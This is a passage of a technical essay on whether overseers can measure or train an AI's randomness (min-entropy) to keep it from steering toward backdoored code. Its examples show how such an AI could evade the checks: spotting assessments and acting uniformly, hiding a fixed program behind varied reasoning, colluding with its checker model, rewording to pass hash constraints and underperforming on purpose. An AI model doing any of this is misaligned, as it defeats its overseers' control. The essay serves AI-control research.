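The problem with rare facts applies only to the Shannon measure. Revealing the fact about one customer in 1,000 takes only 0.0114 bits of mutual information because the rare case counts for so little in the average. Maximal leakage, the worst-case measure of dependence, does not depend on how rare the case is, and here it is one bit. If the overseer caps maximal leakage at 0.1 bits, no message can be more than about 7 percentage points more likely when the fact is true than when it is false.

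## Which measure can be checked on a real model

A limit on either entropy is useful only if an overseer can check whether a model meets it. Shannon entropy is easier to measure, because a language model computes a probability for every token it writes. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, as *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its probability is 1/64 and its surprise is 6 bits, the sum of the tokens' surprises. You can estimate the Shannon entropy by sampling answers to one task and averaging their surprises.

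If the surprise of an answer has a standard deviation of 10 bits, the average over 1,000 answers has a standard error of about 0.3 bits. That is accurate enough to estimate a quantity near 100 bits, but not to find a backdoor.

Suppose an AI follows the coin-flip plan on a task with 2^100 acceptable programs and writes the backdoored one with probability 0.001. The Shannon entropy of its choice is 99.91 bits, only 0.09 below the maximum. A set of 1,000 samples has a 37% chance of not including the backdoored program. If the standard deviation is 10 bits, detecting a drop of 0.09 bits would take about 50,000 samples, and the overseer would also have to know log2 N to within a few hundredths of a bit.

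If the backdoored program turns up, it is easy to spot in a list of individual surprises, because its surprise is 10 bits and the others are about 100 bits each. An overseer should therefore look at the list as well as the average.

Both entropies are harder to measure when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, because the token probabilities in the answer depend on that reasoning. An AI could write different reasoning every time and always end with the same backdoored program. The program would have zero entropy even though the whole text had hundreds of bits. To find the program's own probability, the overseer has to average over many samples of reasoning.

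### Searching for the most likely answer

Min-entropy depends on the most likely whole answer, and picking the most likely token at each step may not find it. Suppose a model starts with token A 60% of the time and then chooses evenly among 1,000 continuations. The other 40% of the time, it starts with token B and always continues the same way. Picking the most likely token at each step leads to an answer that starts with A and has probability 0.0006, which would put the min-entropy at 10.7 bits. The most likely answer starts with B and has probability 0.4, so the true min-entropy is 1.3 bits.

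Beam search keeps several partial answers at each step instead of one. An AI could still evade it by starting its backdoored program with an unusual line that it writes only once in 1,000 tasks. If ten other openings are more common, a beam search that keeps ten partial answers drops the unusual one, even if every later token in that program is certain. Any answer that a search finds gives only an upper limit on the min-entropy, so a search that misses the most likely answer makes the model look safer than it is.

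Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, measured how often such searches fail. They compared them with a search guaranteed to find an English-to-German model's most likely translation. A text's probability can only fall as it gets longer, so the guaranteed search can abandon any partial translation that is already less likely than the likeliest complete one found so far. Taking the likeliest token each time missed the most likely translation for 73.6% of 2,169 sentences. Beam search missed it for 57.7% when it kept ten partial translations at each step and for 53.6% when it kept a hundred.

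The most likely translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences. This also happens with larger models. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, ran an exact search on the language model LLaMA-7B and found that the most likely response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. The figure was 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions trained to follow instructions.

Yoshida and colleagues explain that even a perfectly trained model could behave like this when a task has many good answers. They imagine a scientific paper with 2^100 possible good abstracts, and training data in which one abstract in a trillion is replaced by one of ten bad texts. A model that learned this distribution exactly would almost never produce a bad text, but each bad text would be far more likely than any single good abstract, so the model's min-entropy would be about 43 bits instead of 100. An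 overseer should therefore calculate min-entropy over acceptable answers only, so that a harmless failure such as an empty file doesn't determine the result.

Leaving out the short failures makes exact search much slower, because the remaining answers are less likely, so the search can abandon fewer partial ones. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations longer than a quarter of the source sentence, they stopped any search that took more than a day on one processor. Their results cover 73% of the sentences. Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most likely output of a given length only for lengths up to 12 tokens.

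### How hard the problem is in general

Watson (2014), in *The Complexity of Estimating Min-Entropy*, showed that estimating the min-entropy of a program that turns random bits into an output, even to within one bit, is at least as hard as any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Computer scientists believe that the hardest problems in NP have no fast algorithm. One of Watson's proofs uses a form of the coin-flip plan, in which a program outputs a fixed string if its random bits pass some test and a random string otherwise. Knowing the program's min-entropy would let someone estimate roughly how many inputs pass the test, which can be very hard to count.

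Shannon entropy is also believed to be hard to estimate for arbitrary programs (Goldreich, Sahai and Vadhan, 1999). It is easier to estimate for language models because they compute the probability of each text they produce. Finding the most likely text can still be hard. In *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017) proved that this problem is NP-complete for recurrent networks, an older kind of language model, even when the text has a limited length.

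But an overseer may only need to know whether any answer is likelier than a chosen limit p. *Computing the Most Probable String with a Probabilistic Finite State Machine* (de la Higuera and Oncina, 2013) uses a simple counting argument. The probabilities of all openings of a given length add up to at most 1, so fewer than 1/p openings of that length can be likelier than p. If p is one in a million and programs have up to 1,000 tokens, a search that drops every opening below the limit has to extend fewer than a billion openings. This takes about as much computation as writing a million programs, and it settles with certainty whether the model meets a 20-bit floor on that task. For a 90-bit floor, the search could have to extend as many as 10^30 openings.

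### What samples can establish

Sampling gives a similar guarantee, but with less than full certainty. An overseer can sample about 3/p answers and compute the probability of each. If none has probability p or more, the overseer can be 95% confident that no such answer exists, because an answer of probability p fails to appear in n samples with probability (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% when n is 3/p.

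| Min-entropy floor (bits) | Largest permitted probability | Answers to sample |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1 in 1,000 | 3,100 |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | 3.1 million |
| 30 | about 1 in a billion | 3.2 billion |
| 90 | about 1 in 10^27 | 4 × 10^27 |

These numbers apply to a single task. The earlier example of a harmful set needed the 90-bit floor, which neither sampling nor exact search can verify.

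The same calculation works for a class of bad outputs if the overseer can recognise them. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) uses it to test whether a model has forgotten facts that developers tried to remove. Models that seemed to have forgotten the facts when they always chose the most likely token still revealed most of them when researchers sampled repeatedly. The paper counts the leaks in n samples and calculates an upper confidence bound on the probability of a leak. If there are no leaks, the 95% bound is about 3/n.

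An overseer who sees the answers but not their probabilities has to look for repeats. If a million answers contain no repeat, then with 95% confidence no answer has a probability above about 4.7 in a million, so the min-entropy is at least 17.7 bits. Repeats can also be used to estimate collision entropy. According to Skórski, estimating k bits of it takes roughly 2^(k/2) samples, or about a million for 40 bits. But 40 bits of collision entropy guarantee only 20 bits of min-entropy, so counting matching pairs improves little on the first bound.

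Counting repeated samples is still useful when the same backdoor can be written in many ways. The model's reported probability covers only one exact text, and adding up the probabilities of all the equivalent programs is usually impossible. But an overseer who can group programs by behaviour can count how often samples fall into the same group.

Checking each answer as the AI delivers it takes much less computation, because it needs no search or extra samples. For a 20-bit floor, the overseer calculates the answer's probability and rejects any answer above 2^−20. If the AI gets at most R attempts, no single text reaches the user with probability above R · 2^−20. However, this check also rejects harmless answers on tasks that have few acceptable ones, and it does nothing against a backdoor spread over many wordings.

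### Capping the probability of each token

Another way to guarantee a lower bound on min-entropy is to cap the probability of every token. If the cap is 0.9, no 200-token answer can have a probability above 0.9^200, so the min-entropy is at least 30 bits.

However, the earlier code determines many of the tokens in a program. Once a bracket's contents are complete, the closing bracket has to follow, and a variable's name must be the same each time it appears. A good model gives such tokens a probability close to 1, but the cap would make it write something else 10% of the time. If 900 tokens of a 1,000-token program are determined in this way, the chance of getting all of them right is about 10^−41.

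A less damaging rule would require only some of the tokens to be uncertain. If every possible answer includes at least 20 tokens that each have a probability of 1/2 or less, the min-entropy is at least 20 bits. But the overseer would have to establish this for every answer, including ones that never appeared in testing. An AI could be uncertain about many tokens in almost every answer and still have one answer in which it is certain of every token after the first few.

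### How NIST tests hardware noise

Engineers face a similar measurement problem with the physical noise sources that supply random numbers. As Skórski describes it, NIST's standard for assessing these sources, SP 800-90B, first tests whether the samples look independent and identically distributed. If they do, the engineer estimates min-entropy from how often the most common value appears. Otherwise, the engineer runs several estimators and takes the lowest result. One models how each bit depends on the bits before it, while others measure how well the data compress or how soon values repeat.

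The device keeps testing itself during use. These health tests have to be simple enough to run on a small chip. They raise an alarm if the source gets stuck on one value or if some value becomes too common.

This works best for sources that repeat a few values. Skórski notes that the model of dependence between bits becomes impractical at about 16 bits, where it has 2^32 entries to estimate. Skórski also notes that its bounds are close only for probabilities above roughly 0.1. There are far more possible programs than values in such a source. If a million sampled programs are all different, NIST's cautious formula for the most common value gives a min-entropy estimate of about 18 bits, whether the true min-entropy is 20 bits or 100.

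NIST's method also relies on the source behaving in use much as it did in the laboratory. Skórski warns that physical sources can change with their surroundings, which is one reason for health tests. An AI could recognise that it is being tested, choose uniformly throughout the assessment, and write the backdoor only for the server it wants to enter. A health test would not detect this, because the backdoor would be rare and each task would differ from the last.

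No statistical test can confirm that a random number generator is good, which is why the standards cover the raw noise as well as the finished numbers. An AI that chooses its answers with a secret key could pass every test in SP 800-90B. The standard is more useful for the hardware that supplies the sampler's seed, because that hardware has no aims of its own.

### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

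In *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, compared several methods for estimating the probability of events too rare to appear in ordinary samples. ARC gave random inputs to small language models with one, two or four layers, which always output their most likely next token. Each method estimated how often that token would be a particular target token. For each of eight input distributions, ARC chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

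The most accurate methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution changed to make the target token more common, then corrects for the change. If an input is 1,000 times as likely under the changed distribution as under the original, each time it produces the target counts as one thousandth of an occurrence. ARC also tried activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's internal values and calculates how often they would produce the target. This did worse than importance sampling but better than ordinary sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that treating uncorrelated values as independent is one source of error in such extrapolation, and that it mostly makes rare events look too likely.

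To study steering on a particular task, an overseer would keep the prompt fixed and measure the randomness in the answer. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare events this way. They adjust the model's weights until it produces the event often, then sample from the adjusted model and multiply each occurrence by the ratio of its original probability to its new one. They tested more than 300 events on two models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. Most of these events were the appearance of a certain token somewhere in the output, because they could calculate its true probability precisely.

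Ordinary sampling needs about 100 billion outputs to estimate a one-in-a-billion probability with a standard error of 10%. For single-token events rarer than one in 10 million, the new method was on average over 800 times as efficient, even counting the computation needed to adjust the weights. After that adjustment, 128 outputs from the smaller model were enough for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of about 16 (about 4 bits of surprise) of the true probability, on average across these events.

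The gains can be much smaller for events that depend on the meaning of a text. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged but pause it partway through its outputs. They copy partial texts that seem to be heading towards the event and drop some of the others, adjusting each text's weight in the estimate to keep the estimate unbiased. On one prompt, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 samples. With 14,336 samples per run, the best version of the method was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling, but the standard deviation between runs was larger than the probability being estimated. Grouping the partial texts at random made the method less efficient than ordinary sampling.

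Yang and colleagues also describe work by Jones and others, who forecast rare behaviour by extrapolating from a limited set of queries to the far larger number a model receives in use. Such a forecast depends on rare cases continuing the pattern of more common ones. An AI that behaves normally except on one chosen task could break that pattern without changing its answer to any sampled query.

Most of these methods need the overseer to say in advance what event to look for. Yang and colleagues, for example, estimate how often a given token appears by training the adjusted model to produce it. They warn that if the adjusted model finds only some of the ways an event can happen, the estimate may be far too low and the samples may give no sign of it. But an overseer measuring min-entropy doesn't know in advance which answer the AI favours.

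One way around this is to search for an answer with unusually low surprise, whatever it contains. According to Yang and colleagues, Dorman and others have already used a text's log probability as a score in rare-event sampling. The Dorman method makes small changes to an existing text and keeps some of the results, so it has trouble reaching a likely text that is unlike its neighbours. When Yang and colleagues tested it on events with known probabilities below about one in 100,000, it found none. A single backdoored program among 2^100 ordinary ones could be isolated in the same way.

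ARC gives an example in which even a perfect search would be too slow. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit string that looks random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, so importance sampling would estimate the probability of that hash as zero. Treating the hash as random immediately estimates it well, at 2^−256. Activation extrapolation can also estimate the probability of an event without finding an example, which is why ARC is interested in it even though it performed worse than importance sampling in the experiments.

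## Which entropy the proposed training methods control

An overseer who can't measure a model's min-entropy could still try to train the model to choose at random. Most of the proposed methods modify reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to each task, a checker scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) point out in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that when the checker only passes or fails an answer, ordinary reinforcement learning gives an AI the same reward whether it always gives one correct answer or spreads its choices evenly among the correct ones. They show that training tends to settle on a few answers anyway. A more likely answer appears more often among the samples, so it receives more of the updates and becomes even more likely, while an answer that is never sampled becomes less likely. In their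 toy model with three correct outputs, most of the probability ended up on the one that was most likely at the start. When the outputs started equally likely, chance determined which one came to dominate. In the same way, a coding AI with a mild habit of writing the shell version of the mount file could come to write it almost every time, even though the tests never favour that choice.

### Entropy bonuses

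An entropy bonus gives the model extra reward for being random. If the bonus applies to whole answers, training maximises

average reward + τ · H

where H is the Shannon entropy of the answers and τ is the reward for each bit. The best possible distribution gives an answer with reward R a probability proportional to 2^(R/τ). Equally rewarded answers are then equally likely, so the Shannon entropy and the min-entropy of the choice among acceptable answers both reach their maximum.

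Failing answers also keep some probability. Lochab and colleagues state that a small enough bonus makes uniform choice among correct answers optimal, but this is strictly true only in the limit as τ approaches zero. Suppose that 2^100 of 2^1000 possible texts pass the tests. With τ = 0.01, each passing text is 2^100 times as likely as each failing one, but failing texts are so numerous that the optimal AI almost always fails. With τ = 0.001, the optimal AI almost never fails.

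A bonus that small does little to discourage steering. Writing one backdoored program with probability 0.1 lowers H by 9.5 bits, which reduces the reward by 0.0095, about as much as failing one task in 100. In general, an AI's total score is below the best possible total by τ times its KL divergence from the optimal distribution. If training gets within 0.001 of the best total, the Shannon entropy can still be one bit below its 100-bit maximum, and a single answer can then have a probability of about 0.011. The two entropies agree at the exact optimum, but near it the bonus controls only the shortfall in Shannon entropy.

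Developers usually calculate the bonus from tokens. *DyJR* (2026) gives the standard form, which averages the Shannon entropy of the next-token distribution over the positions in the answers. The sum of the token entropies would, on average, equal the Shannon entropy of the whole text, as with GPT-5.2's passwords. Dividing by length removes this equality, so a high token average doesn't guarantee that the answer has high entropy of any kind.

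Entropy bonuses have had disappointing results in experiments, even for ordinary purposes. In *DyJR*, average accuracy was 29.7% with a bonus and 29.8% without one. Lochab and colleagues measured variety by the share of mathematical expressions in a correct solution that did not appear in other correct solutions to the same problem. This share averaged 0.182 after ordinary training and 0.154 after training with an entropy bonus.

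### How training changes entropy

Researchers who report that a model's entropy "collapsed" during reinforcement learning usually mean the entropy averaged over tokens. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) defines "policy entropy" this way and describes its rapid drop. *No Free Lunch* (2025) cites a formula that Cui and others fitted to training runs, performance = −a · e^H + b, so accuracy rises as the token entropy H falls.

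*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies three influences on how far entropy falls during training: the diversity of the training data, updates based on samples from an older version of the model, and the clipping threshold, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability. According to *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), suitable clipping limits can prevent entropy collapse without an entropy bonus.

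Token entropy can rise while the answers become more predictable. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 responses per question from models before and after reinforcement learning and calculated the Shannon entropy of the final answers.

| Model | Token entropy, before and after | Final-answer entropy, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
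| ProRL | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 | 54.5% → 65.4% |
| DAPO-32B | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 | 43.0% → 61.3% |

A developer who tracked only average token entropy would have concluded that both models had become more random. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) also reports a drop in final-answer entropy, based on 256 responses per question. The drop occurred at every difficulty level, including on questions the original model almost never solved, where the trained model often settled on a wrong answer.

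Most of these questions have a single right answer, so a model should concentrate on it. Steering depends on the variety among *correct* solutions, and Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, separate that part of the entropy from the rest. If a model passes with probability p, the Shannon entropy of its whole output is exactly

H = h(p) + p · H(passing outputs) + (1 − p) · H(failing outputs)

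where h(p) is the entropy of passing or failing. Suppose an AI fails 20% of the time, in 2^200 equally likely ways, and otherwise always writes the same backdoored program. Its Shannon entropy is 40.7 bits, but its choice among acceptable programs has none.

Yu and colleagues trained models of two sizes with six reinforcement learning methods. Token entropy was higher in failed attempts than in successful ones for every trained model, so part of the fall in entropy probably comes from the models making fewer mistakes. They also grouped valid solutions by strategy and calculated an effective number of strategies, which is 2 to the power of the Shannon entropy of the groups. Training reduced this number in every case they could report, but the models kept between 84% and nearly 100% of it.

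The effective number of strategies comes from an average, so it can fall only slightly even when a model develops a strong new preference. If a model starts with ten equally likely strategies and raises one from 10% to 28%, it keeps 88% of its effective number, but its min-entropy over strategies falls from 3.3 bits to 1.8. Yu and colleagues used only one training run per method and size, and had a language model judge which solutions were valid.

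*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) reports that two methods meant to increase diversity raised entropy without improving reasoning. Its own method, *DyJR*, instead encourages the model to stay close to a store of recent successful answers. When the task was to turn questions into database queries, the model's answers to 95% of questions showed only one of the strategies the researchers looked for after ordinary training, while 89% showed at least two after training with *DyJR*.

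### GFlowNets

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to sample answers in proportion to their reward instead of seeking the highest reward. Probability flows like water that enters at the first token and divides at each later choice, reaching each complete answer in proportion to its reward. If equally good answers are equally likely, an AI cannot favour one for a hidden purpose.

Language-model versions usually make the probability proportional to e^(βR), where β sets how strongly the reward counts. For each sampled answer y, training reduces the "trajectory balance" loss

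(log Z + log p(y) − β · R(y))²

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the loss is zero for every answer, the model matches the target exactly.

When the model doesn't yet match the target, training again reduces a Shannon-type distance. *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proves that the expected gradient of this loss points in the same direction as the gradient of the KL divergence between the model and the target. *PowerFlow* (2026) credits the formal result to Zimmermann and others in 2023. The loss itself is more sensitive than KL divergence to one answer that is far too likely, because it squares the log ratio. With 2^100 acceptable answers and the best value of Z, a loss of 1 (in squared bits) still allows one answer a probability of about one in 7,600, compared with one in 92 for a KL divergence of 1 bit.

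*FlowRL* also changes the target, multiplying e^(βR) by the original model's probability of giving the answer, so equally rewarded answers keep their original relative odds. If the original model writes the shell version twice as often as the list version, a perfectly trained model does too. The overseer then has to trust the original model as a baseline. With pass-or-fail rewards, the exact target does cap the ratio of an answer's new probability to its original one. If the original model passes 10% of the time, training can make no answer more than ten times as likely, which is a max-divergence of 3.3 bits.

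Real training may end far from that target. *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing *FlowRL*'s learned estimate of Z with random numbers raised accuracy slightly, from 35.6% to 36.2%. Good test scores are therefore weak evidence that a model has matched the target distribution. *GFlowRL* instead estimates Z from the sampled answers, which kept training stable for models with up to 235 billion parameters. The paper describes its result about the target as a property of the desired end point, "not a guarantee" that training reaches it.

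Two of the changes that stabilise this training also weaken its control over the probability of any single answer. *GFlowRL* divides each answer's log ratio by its length, so an error of only 0.05 bits per token leaves a 1,000-token program 2^50 times too likely. It also clips the largest mismatches, so an answer that is far too likely gets no stronger a correction than one just past the clipping limit.

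### Training for uniform choice

Lochab and colleagues aim directly for a uniform choice among correct answers. One of their arguments for it amounts to maximising min-entropy. They suppose that a change in circumstances disables a correct answer, and they ask which distribution keeps the most probability in the worst case. The worst case is losing the most likely answer, which leaves 1 − p_max, and a uniform choice makes that as large as possible.

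The training penalty, however, is the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which averages the log ratio over a uniform draw instead of over the AI's own answers. A single backdoored answer has a weight of only 1/N in this average, however often the AI gives it. If that answer has probability p and the other answers are equally likely, the penalty is about log2(1/(1 − p)). The table compares the measures for N = 2^100.

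| Probability of the backdoored answer | Shannon deficiency (bits) | Lochab and colleagues' penalty (bits) | Min-entropy deficiency (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 93.4 |
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 0.15 | 96.7 |
| 0.5 | 49.0 | 1.0 | 99.0 |

This penalty is severe when an AI neglects correct answers, and infinite if it never gives one of them, which suits the method's purpose. On five mathematics benchmarks, the method raised the share of problems that models solved at least once in 64 attempts by an average of 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points over ordinary training. But the penalty hardly discourages an AI from favouring one answer while keeping all the others possible.

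### The randomisation game

*Unexploitable search* proposes a game between two models, Alice and Bob, instead of an entropy bonus:

1. Bob sees the task and secretly chooses a classifier, a rule that flags some answers as "evil".
2. Alice gives an answer without seeing the classifier.
3. If the classifier doesn't flag the answer, Alice wins.
4. If the classifier flags it, Bob wins only by giving an unflagged answer with a similar score.

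The last rule stops Bob from flagging everything. For the mount task, Bob could flag programs that use a shell and then supply one that uses a list. A flagged answer doesn't have to be harmful, and Bob gains by flagging whatever Alice tends to write. Alice therefore has to vary the answers without knowing which hidden purpose Bob's classifier represents.

The entropy measure this game controls depends on which classifiers Bob may use. The post does not work this out, but it follows from the rules. Suppose each classifier flags just one of the N acceptable answers. Bob can always supply another acceptable answer, so if he names answer y, he wins with probability p(y). His best chance of winning is the probability of Alice's most likely answer, which is 2^−H_min. Alice does best by choosing uniformly, which limits his chance to 1/N. If her strategy keeps Bob's chance within e of 1/N, whichever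 answer he names, no answer has a probability above 1/N + e. For a large N and an e of one in a million, this guarantees about 20 bits of min-entropy.

If each classifier instead flags one behaviour however it is worded, the same argument limits how far the min-entropy over behaviours can fall, so Alice gains nothing by varying the variable names.

With no restriction on the classifiers, Bob does better by flagging every acceptable answer except one and then supplying that one. Alice wins only by giving the same answer, so Bob leaves her *least* likely answer unflagged. Uniform choice is still Alice's best strategy, and the proof sketch in the post fits this version. But being near the equilibrium now puts almost no limit on the probability of her most likely answer. Suppose Alice writes one backdoored program 10% of the time and otherwise chooses evenly among the rest of 2^100 programs.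 Her chance of winning falls by less than 10^−31, which no training process could detect. When each classifier flags a single answer, Bob can name the backdoored program and beat the same Alice in one game in ten.

A limit on min-entropy therefore requires both classifiers that flag little and a Bob who can find Alice's most likely answer. If Bob is weak, a low win rate doesn't show that min-entropy is high, because he may have failed to find that answer.

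Pfau and Irving acknowledge that with unlimited computing power, the game leads to the same uniform choice as an entropy bonus, but they hope it will work better in practice if Bob's classifiers come from short prompts. A prompt's classifier flags an answer if adding the prompt makes a base model less likely to write it. For example, "Pass the paths as a list" should flag the shell version. No short prompt describes an arbitrary renaming of variables, so the game would ignore that kind of variety. Pfau and Irving expect training to converge exponentially faster than with a token-entropy bonus if prompts whose length grows only with the logarithm of the solution's length can describe everything relevant to safety. But a subtle backdoor may not have a description that short.

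They also warn that the two models could collude. If both have the same misaligned goal, Bob could avoid the classifiers that would expose Alice's preferences, so training would never correct those preferences.

### Could the game reward harmful answers?

The weak goal of ½ carries over to this game if every bad output has a good one nearby with a similar score, which Pfau and Irving call the symmetric solutions assumption. Even then, the argument fails if many bad outputs share the same good neighbour.

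Greenblatt objected that with a restricted set of classifiers, the game could train a well-behaved AI to do harm. Any set that includes a classifier for harmful answers probably includes one for harmless answers too. If Alice always gives harmless answers, Bob can win every time by flagging harmless answers and supplying a harmful one with a similar score. With only those two classifiers, the game is matching pennies, in which one player tries to match the other's choice of heads or tails. Alice's best strategy is then to give a harmful answer half the time.

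The first reply was that nearly all high-scoring answers should be good, so an Alice who is always harmless would be close to the equilibrium. Greenblatt answered that this assumes the full randomisation the restricted classifiers were meant to replace. The defender of the post agreed that the restricted game differs significantly but still doubted that reversed classifiers would matter much. Bob prefers narrow classifiers, such as one that accepts only research proposals drawing on a particular paper, and most of these have nothing to do with safety. The defender added that it is easy for an answer to avoid every hidden goal, but one that serves many at once should look bad.

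A simple example shows how the two positions are related. Suppose Bob has 1,000 prompts, each accepting a separate group of answers, and one accepts only backdoored programs. Alice does best by dividing her answers equally among the groups, so she writes a backdoor once in 1,000 tasks. With only two prompts, the rate would be one half, as Greenblatt feared. The rate depends on the share of *prompts* that accept harmful answers, which may be much higher or lower than the share of acceptable programs that are harmful. The designer's choice of Bob's prompts therefore determines how much harm the game encourages.

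Another remark in the comments was that the outcome probably depends mostly on how far from the equilibrium training can stop. Making training converge quickly is likely to require some idea of which outputs might be dangerous, which leads naturally to something like Greenblatt's preferred method, a penalty for departing from human imitation.

### Random hash constraints

Computer scientists also force a random choice by picking a random hash function that turns each solution into k bits and accepting only solutions whose hash is all zeros. About one solution in 2^k passes, so finding one takes about 2^k attempts. Raising k until the reward drops also gives an estimate of how many good solutions exist.

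If the overseer draws the hash function after the AI's preferences are fixed, any particular solution passes with probability 2^−k. The AI can give a solution only if it passes, so a k-bit hash guarantees at least k bits of min-entropy, whatever the AI prefers. The guaranteed randomness comes from the hash function, not from the AI. The drawback is the number of attempts required. Guaranteeing 20 bits takes about a million attempts per task, and Pfau and Irving expect practical tasks to need a k in the thousands.

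Hashing the text also lets an AI reword an idea until it passes. An idea with 2^m wordings has on average 2^(m−k) wordings that pass. If m equals k, at least one passes about 63% of the time, and if m is k + 3, at least one almost always does. Blocking a backdoor that has 2^80 wordings would require k to be well above 80, and an honest AI would then need more than 2^80 attempts to find any acceptable answer.

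AISI lists this loophole among its open problems and asks how to restrict the parts of a solution that matter. Hashing a normal form or a description of the program's behaviour would remove the benefit of rewording, but the overseer would first have to define that form. AISI also asks how to stop an AI from deliberately underperforming. An overseer who raises k until the reward drops relies on the AI to keep finding solutions. If a task has 2^30 distinct solutions but the AI deliberately stops finding them at k = 5, the overseer will set k too low and leave it about 2^25 solutions to choose from.

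### The missing tests

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment with the randomisation game, or any theory beyond the original post of May 2025. In *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, UK AISI asks researchers to test GFlowNets, entropy bonuses, KL penalties and "diversity games" against exploitable search, and to build a simple benchmark that would reveal failures. UK AISI says it knows of no earlier work on these questions.

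The nearest evidence comes from simpler games. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) tested games such as rock paper scissors, where a predictable player loses. Alignment training generally made models easier for a fixed opponent to exploit. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) fitted an opponent to half of each model's replies in a version of matching pennies and tested that opponent on the other half. Against six models, the opponent gained between 16% and 56% of its equilibrium payoff. When the models could use a randomiser, the gain ranged from roughly zero to 14%. Access to a randomiser therefore helps a model whose task is to be unpredictable, but these games give the model no hidden purpose that would be a reason to ignore the randomiser.

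In the comments on *Unexploitable search*, a defender of the post described a more direct test. Researchers would first train a model to imitate code with vulnerabilities, then train it on the game and measure how quickly its rate of vulnerable code returned to normal. The defender would be fairly confident in the method if the number of training steps needed grew only in proportion to the number of bad examples. This experiment would show whether the game can undo a learned tendency to write vulnerable code, but a low vulnerability rate on ordinary tasks wouldn't rule out one chosen backdoor on a rare task.
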